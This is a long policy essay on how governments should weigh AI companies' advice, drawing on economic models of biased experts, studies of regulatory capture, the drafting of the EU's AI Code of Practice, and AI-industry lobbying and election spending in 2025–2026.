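Suppose the company can prove what x is, and the government assumes x is 0 if the company says nothing. A company with b = 0.1 that knows x is 0.6 would like a rule of 0.7. It gets 0.6 if it shows its evidence and 0 if it stays silent, so it shows the evidence. The same reasoning applies to any value of x above 0. The public's loss falls to zero, which neither free delegation nor a cap can achieve. The case for giving companies input but not the final say is therefore strongest when outsiders can verify the input.

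However, the government has to know that the evidence exists. It can't infer much from a company's silence if the company may never have run the test, and a company that ran twenty tests can publish only the five best results. A law requiring companies to run named tests and report every result would deal with both problems, provided that someone independent, such as an auditor, can see the raw data.

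Another remedy is to consult someone with the opposite bias. Krishna and Morgan's *A Model of Expertise* (1999) describes two fully informed experts who know about each other and speak in turn. Hearing both always helps if their biases are opposite, unless both are extremists, who reveal nothing. When they are biased in the same direction, hearing both is no better than hearing only the less biased one. In the published version (2001), a longer debate with a chance for rebuttal can bring out the whole truth.

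A legislator who invites five frontier companies to discuss a costly testing requirement has probably invited five experts with the same bias. She might learn more from one of them and an insurer who would have to pay for accidents. Consulting several companies works better in the dispute over open-weight models, because companies that sell closed models want different rules from those that gain from open ones. But in Krishna and Morgan's model, both experts know the same facts. In practice, each company knows most about its own systems, so a second one may have something new to report even if its interests are identical to the first's.

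### Formal and real authority

Even a government that keeps the final say in law may not have it in practice. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. An expert can have real authority without any formal authority. The person with the right to decide can always overrule him, but if she knows much less than he does and their aims aren't too far apart, she will approve whatever he proposes for fear of picking something worse.

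For example, suppose a regulator learns the relevant facts in 20% of cases and the company in 90%. She makes her own choice in that 20%. In another 72% (0.8 × 0.9), only the company is informed, and she approves its proposal. In the remaining 8%, neither knows enough to act, so nothing goes ahead. The regulator has the final say by law in every case, but the company decides nearly three quarters of them.

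Aghion and Tirole find that subordinates gain real authority when their superior is overloaded, when a decision is urgent, and when several superiors share the oversight. A small agency that had to review many models before launch dates chosen by the companies would be overloaded and rushed. Aghion and Tirole also note that outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished. A regulator who first hears of a model when the company is ready to release it is in a similar position.

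Hiring more experts would give the regulator more real authority, but the company might then do less research because she would overrule it more often. Suppose the company's favourite option gives the public 60% of the benefit of the best option. With the original figures, the public gets about 63% of the greatest possible benefit. If the regulator's 20% rose to 50% and the company's 90% fell to 70% in response, the public would get 71%, before the cost of the extra staff. The gain would disappear if the company's figure fell below about 44%.

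A company may also disclose less to a regulator that has the power to use the information against it. Aghion and Tirole expect this when the two sides' aims are far enough apart. When the aims are close, giving the regulator formal authority may lead the company to disclose more.

### What the model leaves out

The government has to know the company's bias, b, to choose the best cap, but it can only estimate it. Moderate mistakes aren't disastrous. If the government sets the cap at 0.9 when b is really 0.3, the public loses 0.063. If it sets the cap at 0.7 when b is really 0.1, the public loses 0.015. Relying on advice would be worse in both cases, with losses of 0.083 and 0.031. If the two biases are equally likely, the best cap is about 0.78. That is slightly stricter than 0.8, the best cap for the average bias, because the loss grows with the square of b. A mistake about the direction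 of the bias is more serious. A company that wants to keep out rivals may ask for rules that are too strict, and a cap on permissiveness wouldn't prevent that.

Squared error also treats excessive strictness and excessive permissiveness as equally bad, which is wrong when permissiveness could lead to catastrophe. If permissive errors are ten times as bad, the best cap satisfies (1 − c)² = 10b². For b = 0.1, it falls from 0.9 to about 0.68. If they are twenty-five times as bad, it falls to 0.5. The company keeps some discretion in both cases, but these calculations rely on averages, which are a poor guide when a single error could be irreversible.

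The government in the model wants only what is best for the public. Suppose instead that the official in charge prefers rules 0.15 more permissive than the public's ideal, perhaps because she hopes for a job in the industry. For a company with b = 0.3, she would set the cap at 1.0, while the best cap for the public is 0.7. The public's loss would be 0.072, so her cap would provide only half the benefit of the best one. Whether to take a decision away from a company therefore depends partly on who in government would make it instead.

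Finally, the model assumes that one rule is best for the public and that the company knows which one. For many AI decisions this isn't true, because members of the public want different things.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

Enough evidence would settle a factual question, such as how often a model gives a novice working instructions for a weapon, but a value question remains open even when everyone agrees about the facts. Two people might agree that releasing a model would speed up the search for new drugs and carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping someone start an epidemic, and still disagree about releasing it. One may think mostly of patients waiting for treatment, and the other of people who never agreed to take the risk.

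The main reason to defer to a company is that it knows things others don't. Its engineers may well know more than anyone else about how a model behaves, but they have no special knowledge of how much danger other people should have to accept. There is therefore little reason to defer to a company on questions of value, even if it is unbiased.

Many practical questions combine technical matters with value judgments, and some value judgments look like technical details. Suppose a company gives a model 300 chances to produce a dangerous answer and it never does. That is reassuring, but a model that gave dangerous answers 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of giving none in that test. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 trials. A statistician can calculate these numbers, but deciding whether 1% is low enough, or whether the extra trials are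 worth the delay, requires a judgment about how much risk is acceptable.

Anthropic's draft bill also mixes factual questions with value judgments. Whether a model is likely to cause $1 billion of damage is a factual question, though a very hard one. But choosing $1 billion, rather than $100 million or $10 billion, as the point at which a court may block a model is a value judgment. A company can properly suggest a figure, but legislators have no reason to give its suggestion more weight than anyone else's.

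### Sorting AI decisions

A company should decide factual matters when its interests are close to the public's and somebody would notice a mistake in time to correct it. When its interests diverge but outsiders can check the facts, it should supply the evidence and let someone else decide. When outsiders can't check the facts in time, limiting the company's choices usually works better than trusting or ignoring it. Questions about values should go to a legislature or a body accountable to one.

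| Decision | Kind of question | The company's part | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing faults that customers notice | Factual | Decides | The company |
| Test methods | Mostly factual | Proposes methods, runs tests, reports all results | A public authority sets the minimum, and the company may add to it |
| Risk thresholds | Mixed | Explains what each threshold would catch | A public authority |
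| Acceptable risk | Value | Supplies evidence | The legislature |
| Release of a particular model | Mostly factual, once the limits exist | Decides within the limits | The company within the limits, a public authority beyond them |
| Who bears the harm | Value | Estimates costs | The legislature and the courts |

Test methods are the hardest to assign, because the company usually knows best which tests would expose a weakness and also has the most to lose from them. If a public authority sets a minimum, the company can't test less, but it can add any test its engineers think of. This is useful only if testing more than the law requires doesn't leave the company worse off, so the authority might treat a danger the company reports promptly more leniently than one it missed.

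A risk threshold is a test result that triggers a consequence, such as compulsory safeguards. The company can say how many harmless models a given threshold would hold back and how many dangerous ones it would let through. Choosing between those two errors is a value judgment, and the company suffers most of the harm from holding back a harmless model but perhaps little of the harm from letting a dangerous one through.

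Limiting companies' discretion could do the most good in decisions about releasing models, if the limit applies to things an inspector can see. A public authority might let a company sell any model that passes the required tests, restrict a model that fails one to vetted customers, and require advance approval for any release beyond that. The company would still decide most releases, and it could always hold a model back. Advance approval makes most sense when a mistake would be irreversible, as it could be with open weights, which a developer can't recall. Any such limit can go out of date within months, so it would probably be better to give an agency the power to revise it than to write a fixed figure into a statute.

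Companies have the weakest claim to decide who bears the harm. Their conflict of interest is about as direct as it can be, because somebody else pays whatever they don't, and knowing how the model works hardly helps to decide who should pay. In the early-launch example, a law that capped liability at $10 billion would save the owners $90 billion of their $100 billion after an accident and leave the victims with $90 billion less in compensation.

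One objection is that the public authority in the table often doesn't exist, and a company with a finished model can't wait for one before deciding how much risk to take. The company then has to answer value questions itself. It could at least publish its factual estimates separately from its judgment about what is acceptable, so that a legislature could later accept the estimates but change the judgment.

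## Taking technical advice from companies

If companies supply the evidence and someone else makes the decision, that person needs the evidence in a form they can use. A regulator who wants to know how often a model gives dangerous help usually has to ask the company that built it, and the company has a stake in what the regulator does with the answer. Without lying, the company can avoid giving a useful answer by responding to a slightly different question or burying the right answer in thousands of pages.

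### Six channels for advice

Public comments are the most open way for companies to give governments technical advice. Before making a rule, a US federal agency must usually publish a proposal, invite written comments and consider them. A company can tell the agency how its systems work and what a rule would cost, which outsiders can't easily find out. But its financial interest affects what it leaves out. For example, a developer might estimate the cost of compulsory testing in detail without mentioning how many faults its own tests have caught.

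Executives on advisory bodies can tell officials which capabilities are coming and how soon, and they also help choose what gets discussed. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a 2024 interview study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, includes an expert's account of a senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who left for a policy job at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two people at the first of Schumer's forums on AI.

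Standards committees turn a general duty, such as "adequate" security, into a test that a product can pass or fail. Companies know which measurements are practical, and they can afford to send engineers to years of meetings, which consumer groups rarely can. But they also have an incentive to choose a test that their own products already pass. One expert also suspected some companies of deliberately slowing the committees' work.

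Companies can also lend governments staff or pay for them. An engineer on secondment knows things that aren't written down, such as which safety checks people skip when a deadline is close, but she may also expect to return to her employer. Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, notes in a policy brief that secondments build expertise but raise worries about a revolving door between government and industry. Industry has funded some technical advisers in the US Congress, and a former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that technical expertise of this kind sometimes makes an office less likely to back the most extreme regulation. The advisers may be protecting their sponsors, or they may be able to recognise a bad bill.

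In joint testing, government scientists examine a model themselves. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way in 2024. The company knows how it trained the model and which safeguards it can switch off. But where testing is voluntary, the company also decides which version the testers see and for how long.

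Finally, companies draft legislation, as Anthropic did with its federal bill. They know which wording an engineer could follow. A draft also sets the starting point, so critics spend their time proposing amendments to the company's text.

### Information capture

In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the law professor Wendy Wagner called one danger in these channels "information capture", in which participants gain control over a regulator's decision through the volume and complexity of the information they send. This can happen without bribes or threats, even when all the information is true.

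Suppose an agency has two analysts who can each check 40 pages of technical material a day. In sixty working days, they can check 4,800 pages. If companies file 12,000, the analysts must leave 7,200 unchecked, and they will probably use the companies' summaries to choose which. A patients' group with one part-time volunteer gives up much sooner. The agency then hears mainly from the people who produced the material, because nobody else can follow it.

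Wagner uses "filter failure" to mean that nothing stops companies from sending an agency too much information. The agency has to consider what it receives, and a court may strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important objection. A company that might sue later therefore has good reason to raise every objection it can think of, and it faces no penalty for doing so.

Leaving out important information can stop a regulator from forming her own view as effectively as giving her too much to check. For example, a company might publish its model's success in finding tumours but decline to describe its training data.

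### What experts and news reports can show

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities and policy groups, mostly in the US. None of them worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The researchers counted how many interviews named each channel of influence as important:

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
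| Advocacy, including lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academia | 10 |
| Information management, usually withholding | 9 |
| Status, such as deference to technical experts | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Information overload | 1 |

Agenda-setting means influencing which questions and options get discussed. One interviewee thought companies liked to argue over technical details because they could always produce more statistics than their critics. Another complained that the discussion had focused on text and image generators, leaving out police and military uses.

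Only one interviewee brought up overload, the core of Wagner's theory, while nine talked about companies managing information, usually by withholding it. This suggests that selective information capture was the larger problem in AI policy, at least in early 2024. Companies have the most reason to flood an agency with information when it is writing binding rules, and there were hardly any binding AI rules yet.

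The experts worried most that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that served some public goals and neglected others. They worried less about lax enforcement. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, although that is the classic form of capture and the one David Sacks alleges. One of the three thought AI companies weren't yet trying to do this, because they hadn't managed to commercialise their products, but they have since done so.

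Most interviewees did not believe that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues count a policy as captured only if it harms the public interest and industry influence brought it about. Harm to the public interest is hard to establish when the interviewees named 14 different goals for regulation. The counts of how many interviewees named each mechanism of influence are also less reliable than they look, because the interviewer showed people a table of possible mechanisms before asking which mattered. Interviews with 17 hand-picked experts can help a legislator decide which channels of influence to examine, but they don't measure how much any channel changes the law.

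*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture in five groups, including private meetings, political contributions, sponsored research and disregard for existing law. Two researchers labelled each of 100 news articles and together recorded 249 instances of these mechanisms. The most common justification reported in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 of them, followed by complaints about red tape in 15.

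The labelling took a lot of judgment. Working separately, the two researchers chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion. Some of the categories also assume part of the conclusion. They include "playing victim" and governments "adopting industry framing", so an official who repeats an industry argument counts as an instance of the second whether or not the argument is right.

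The results also depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. They drew 25 from a collection that experts had built up while discussing capture, and the other 75 were Reuters reports published around major AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set and 3% of the second. Neither figure measures how common lobbying is, because reporters write about it when somebody uncovers it and seldom mention it in routine summit reports.

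Birhane and colleagues say they can't show whether any of these mechanisms changed a regulation. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* is similarly cautious about cause, although the person it quotes adds that the findings seem to hint at a link between corporate capture and citizens' loss of influence. To show that companies changed a rule, a researcher would need some idea of what it would have been without them. She might compare successive drafts with the requests companies made in between, or compare two similar rules where companies had access to the drafters of only one.

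### Who brings evidence to regulators

If companies win because they have more technical information, their comments should contain more of it than other people's. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined the sources that commenters cite. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI, from ten agencies. They removed duplicates, appended material and anything shorter than two pages (mostly from individuals), leaving 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract the citations and checked its output against about 100 comments they had labelled by hand.

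A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. The table shows how other groups compared, after adjusting for length, organisation and topic:

| Commenter | All sources, relative to business | Research articles, relative to business |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times | about 8 times |
| Civil society group | 2.3 times | 3.4 times |
| Government body | 2.2 times | 5.6 times |
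| Trade association | 1.7 times | about the same |
| Individual | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |

Businesses mostly cited websites. Their trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as the businesses did, so businesses may be leaving the legal argument to their associations. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture. They describe civil society groups as "honest brokers" who keep more options open by citing evidence from many kinds of sources, and businesses as advocates who rely more on their own standing and experience.

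The researchers also expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, but found no reliable difference. More than half of all commenters cited their own work at least once. Just 38 commenters made 55% of the self-citations, and more of them were civil society groups than businesses. In their discussion, the researchers say that businesses refer to their own research most often, but this doesn't fit their figures, in which about 16% of the research cited by businesses was their own, against 40% for universities. Businesses did stand out for citing their own preprints, which had not yet been through peer review. Preprints made up 64% of their self-citations, against 39% for universities, though this rests on only 117 citations.

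I would be wrong to read the low business count as a lack of information, since a footnote is a poor measure of it.

A company describing its own unreleased model may know more about it than anyone else but have nothing to cite. The method was also poor at detecting flooding, because it adjusted for comment length and left out appended reports, where the excess would be. The "business" category covered every kind of firm, not only AI developers. Nobody yet knows whether the citations influenced the agencies, because many of the proposals haven't led to rules.

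### How the EU wrote its Code of Practice

The drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI involved several of these channels. The AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but gives little detail about how. The code provides that detail. Signing it is voluntary, and a company that follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act.

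The European Commission's AI Office ran the process and appointed 13 independent experts to chair the working groups and write the code. Nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics, campaigners and copyright holders, joined when it opened in September 2024. All could send written comments on the drafts and attend large online meetings. The companies that would have to follow the code also had their own workshops with the chairs.

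The first draft of the code, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination in its list of systemic risks. The third, in March 2025, required companies to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights moved to a second list that companies could choose to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the code was narrowing a law they had already agreed. Copyright holders complained that their protections had weakened too.

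Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, argued in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that the workshops had given model developers a structural advantage and helped them to weaken the code. Birhane and colleagues likewise say that successive drafts diluted the code until protections for human rights became optional.

The Commission said from the start that it would invite developers to separate workshops because the code was intended for them, and it promised to share the minutes with the other participants. The Act partly supports this arrangement, since it lets the AI Office invite developers to help draw up a code and gives civil society and academics a supporting role. There is also a legal argument for the shorter list. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models,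 and a simple hiring program can discriminate without any such capabilities.

The final code, published in July 2025, kept the four compulsory risks but also told companies to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks. The charge that such protections became optional therefore fits the third draft better than the final code. The final code also kept a requirement for independent outside evaluation, with exceptions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

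Meta's refusal suggests that the companies did not get everything they wanted, but they may still have got a good deal. They had better access, and the text moved in a direction many of them favoured. But the US government was also pressing the EU to loosen its rules on AI, and the chairs had the Act's definition to work with. Deciding between these explanations would require a record of each request, the change that followed and the chairs' reason for making it.

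### Disclosure

The usual remedy for an adviser's conflict of interest is disclosure, so that listeners can allow for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Students estimated the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance, with advice from other students who could study the jars closely. The estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guesses were accurate, while others earned more when they were high. In one group whose advisers were paid for high guesses, the estimators were told about this incentive.

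| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | about $16 | about $14 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| High guesses, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

With disclosure, the advisers inflated their advice by about $4 more. The estimators discounted it more heavily, but not by enough, and their estimates still rose by about a dollar. Disclosure left the advisers better off and the estimators, whom it was meant to protect, worse off.

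Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggest two reasons. An adviser who expects listeners to discount what he says may exaggerate to make up for it, much as the model of the biased expert predicts. He may also feel freer to slant his advice because he has given fair warning.

Unlike a student looking at a jar, a government can check some claims, consult other people and remember who misled it last time. Disclosure may also discourage advisers from taking on conflicts of interest. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that when advisers could choose whether to have a conflict, more of them avoided it if they would have to disclose it. This could help with an academic who is considering a consulting contract, but not with OpenAI, which can't avoid the conflict because its business is selling the models it gives evidence about.

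Everyone already knows that OpenAI sells models, so declaring that interest adds very little. It would be more useful to know what the company found in its tests and which results it left out. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed also doubted that transparency rules alone would curb industry influence.

### Research that companies pay for

Disclosure matters more when the adviser looks independent, because a legislator who distrusts a company's account may turn to a university or think tank without knowing that the company helps to fund it. Birhane and colleagues describe sponsored doctorates, joint grants and jobs that let academics draw a company salary while publishing under a university's name. Technology companies also sponsor leading conferences on the harms of algorithms, including the one where Birhane and colleagues presented their paper.

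Researchers can depend on companies for computing power and access to models as well as for money. Universities often lack the computing power to study the largest models, so researchers need a company's help, and an expert told Wei and colleagues that this favours projects that are useful to the company. Critics who need access to a company's next model may also hesitate to publish their criticism, though that is hard to prove.

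Funding can shift the balance of a debate without changing anybody's mind. For example, 100 honest researchers might be evenly split between those who favour strict rules and those who favour light ones, with each publishing one paper a year. If a company's grants allow 30 of those who favour light rules to publish two papers each, a legislator will see 80 papers for light rules and 50 for strict ones, even though the researchers are still evenly split. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support people who already agree with them instead of paying others to change their views.

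Company funding of research also complicates the results on public comments. Tran and colleagues counted a source as a self-citation if one of its authors belonged to the commenter's organisation. If a company pays for a study written entirely by university researchers, the study therefore counts as outside evidence, whether the company or someone else cites it.

Discarding all company-funded research would be a mistake, because it would exclude much of the best technical work. Charitable funders also have views of their own, and several foundations support the laboratory behind Birhane and colleagues' study. Legislators can ask every witness, on any side, who paid for the work, who could have stopped its publication, and whether outsiders can get the data. The last answer usually matters most, because outsiders who have the data can repeat the study rather than take its findings on trust.

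### A procedure for taking advice

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, would avoid much of the problem by reducing the need for advice. He would rely on the general law of contracts, fraud and injury, and let courts adapt it case by case. He argues that legislatures and agencies can't gather enough detailed knowledge to regulate a fast-moving technology well, and that the largest companies tend to shape rules written specially for them. His approach has some appeal, partly because each side in a trial can challenge the other's experts. But courts mostly act after the harm, which is a serious drawback if the harm could be catastrophic.

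An agency can hear both sides, as courts do, without waiting for a disaster. Suppose it has to decide which result on a biological-weapons test should trigger compulsory safeguards. Four steps would make the companies' advice safer to use.

1. Ask for data before recommendations. The agency should write the questions itself, and specify the model versions, the number of trials and the form of the results. It should require every result, failed runs included, with a short summary and an index so that its analysts can find things. Only afterwards should it ask the companies where they would put the threshold. If the recommendation comes first, the companies will tend to choose the data that supports it.

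2. Pay for experts who can check the answers. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI already employ people who can run such tests themselves. An agency could ask them to repeat a sample of the companies' trials, which is much cheaper than repeating all of them and would still make it risky to report false results. Wei and colleagues recommend building this kind of expertise inside government, along with stricter ethics rules for people who move between government and industry. In-house experts are less useful if a company can refuse them access, so the agency needs a legal right to the model as well as the staff to examine it.

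3. Hear people who would lose from opposite mistakes, which here means hospitals, insurers and biosecurity researchers as well as developers. An agency may have to pay the smaller groups for their time, or they won't come. It should also hear them early. One European expert told Wei and colleagues that the stage before anyone has written a proposal may be the most important, because it fixes what the law looks like.

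4. Publish the input and the reasons for following it. A list of meetings is not enough, and neither is a polite acknowledgement. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Alexander Love of 854 US federal rules, in which about two thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. The agency should list the important requests, state which ones it accepted, and point to the evidence that persuaded it. Some test results would help a person trying to build a weapon, and these should stay secret. In that case the agency can publish a summary and let a second public body with security clearance check the full file.

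## Lobbying and election spending

AI companies hire lobbyists to argue their case to governments, and they and their investors pay for advertising that may help decide who gets elected. Both activities are legal in the United States and leave public records, but these show how much a company spent much more clearly than what the spending achieved.

### Lobbying totals and what they leave out

The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires a company with lobbyists in Washington to report every quarter. The company must give its total spending, the bills and subjects its lobbyists worked on, and the agencies and houses of Congress they contacted. These are recent federal totals for five large AI companies:

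| Company | 2025 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29m | $5.99m | $5.9m |
| Google | $13.1m or $16.62m | $3.57m or $5.3m | usually over $3m |
| Nvidia | $4.95m | $1.25m | $2.15m |
| Anthropic | $3.1m | $1.97m | $2.11m |
| OpenAI | $2.99m | $1.2m | $1.53m |

Most of the 2025 figures come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Anthropic's 2025 figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. The second-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). The third-quarter figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones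 en lobby en Washington* (2026), except Meta's, which comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

Google has two figures because analysts count its spending differently. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which cites Bloomberg, has the lower one for 2025, while Issue One's higher figures probably include more of the businesses owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. For the third quarter, the table gives only Google's usual level, from UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). Nvidia's figure isn't quite comparable with the others either, because Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the one in the lobbying law, according to Infobae. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, counts about $7.5 million for these three companies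 in the third quarter, although their own totals add up to $5.79 million. By POGO's count, they spent 61% more than a year earlier.

Lobbying is still very cheap for these companies. The $2.11 million Anthropic spent equals about sixteen minutes of its sales in the same three months. Much of it has little to do with AI safety. Meta's lobbyists worked on privacy and children's online safety, OpenAI's on copyright, and Anthropic's on the electricity costs of data centres.

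Lobbying filings leave out a lot. Anthropic reported lobbying on the export controls in the AI OVERWATCH Act, but a company doesn't have to disclose which side it took. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that readers need the company's public statements to learn its position. A company also doesn't have to name the officials its lobbyists met. Employees who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying don't need to register, so a chief executive who attends a few meetings usually isn't listed. Research grants don't count as lobbying.

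The EU's transparency register covers lobbying of the European Commission, Parliament and Council. Companies list the laws they follow and report their yearly lobbying costs, usually within a band. The Commission also publishes its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists, so journalists can often find out who met whom, which they can't learn from American filings. But the cost figures are the companies' own estimates and come out only once a year, and the register doesn't cover lobbying of national governments in their own capitals, although those governments vote on EU laws.

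### Leading the Future and Public First

Most of the AI money in the 2026 elections went through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't give to candidates or coordinate with them. They report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but it can take several filings to find out who paid for an advertisement. A committee called Think Big spent over $8 million against one candidate for Congress. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* traced most of that committee's money to the super PAC Leading the Future, and from there to individual donors. Sometimes the filings lead only to a nonprofit. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Leading the Future has a nonprofit arm that can run "issue ads" without disclosing its funders.

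Leading the Future started in August 2025 and raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its main donors were OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The Brockmans gave as individuals, though reporters often call it OpenAI's group. The group supports a single national framework for AI instead of separate state laws.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to support candidates who favour stricter rules. Carson said the group had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic gave $20 million (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*). Scripps News later reported that the group's Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

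Meta set up its own super PACs, mainly for state elections. One of them pledged "tens of millions" of dollars, according to Lau, Tolentino and Lennett's *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2025).

### The New York primary

The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June 2026. Alex Bores, one of the candidates, had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which makes large AI developers report on their safeguards against catastrophic risks. Groups favouring AI safety spent $19 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Public First provided about $15 million of the $19 million, going by the total in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic,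 had pledged about $3.5 million more.

Leading the Future argued that the RAISE Act was part of a patchwork of state laws that would slow American companies and help China. After Anthropic's money arrived, the group also portrayed Bores as having been bought. Bores replied that the industry's biggest donors had set out to stop him because he had passed a strong safety law.

Bores lost by about 5,000 votes to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won 39% of the vote. Carson had predicted before the vote that his side would "win either way." Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and after winning he promised to pursue the same kind of AI regulation as Bores.

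It's hard to tell whether Leading the Future's money changed the result. Lasher was already the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him. Bores also had more than twice as much AI money supporting him as opposing him. But the margin was only 5,000 votes, so $8 million of hostile advertising could have decided the race.

Changing the election result may not have been the main purpose. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future's message was that anyone who regulates AI without the industry's input will become a target, while Public First's was that it will support politicians who lead a push for regulation. If Leading the Future's message worked, legislators would have decided against introducing some bills, and those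 decisions would not appear in any filing.

### The November 2026 midterms

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the elections, and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won seats in Congress. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 candidates it backed won. NDTV Profit published these counts when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

Leading the Future's success rate was much higher, but that is poor evidence that its money worked, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Suppose, to use invented probabilities, that 40 of the 48 would each have had a 95% chance of winning without its money, and the other eight a 40% chance. On average, 41 of them would still have won. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, citing WIRED, reports that most of its candidates in close contests lost. They included Darline Graham,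 a Republican senator in South Carolina on whom Leading the Future and a closely linked group spent $4.8 million.

Public First could point to the election of Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado to the House of Representatives. Both had written major state AI laws. But they were also Democrats in a year when their party won both houses of Congress, and voters had turned against the industry. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Candidates who promised to regulate AI would probably have done well without Public First. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both networks had largely stopped supporting candidates directly by the general election.

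Winning candidates don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. The spending also caused trouble among the donors. After the New York race, OpenAI's employees objected to it so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million gift.

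### SB 1047 and federal pre-emption

A company's public position is more informative when there is a specific bill to compare it with. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for a federal agency to license powerful models. California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing in a public letter that such rules should come from the federal government. The two positions are technically consistent, but Congress wasn't close to passing a comparable law, so in practice OpenAI was asking for no binding rules of this kind in the near future.

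Anthropic asked for amendments to the bill. Among other things, it wanted the state to rely on penalizing companies after a disaster instead of policing their precautions beforehand, and it objected to a proposed new state agency. Wiener dropped the agency and narrowed the state's power to sue companies before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it. Anthropic's public letters, which are better evidence of its influence than a spending total, suggest that it helped both to weaken the bill and to improve its chances of becoming law.

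In 2025, the technology industry pressed Congress to stop the states from regulating AI for ten years. This would have been a form of pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill, even though eight large technology companies spent $71 million on federal lobbying that year, according to Issue One. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state law by himself, although Issue One calls the order a moratorium.

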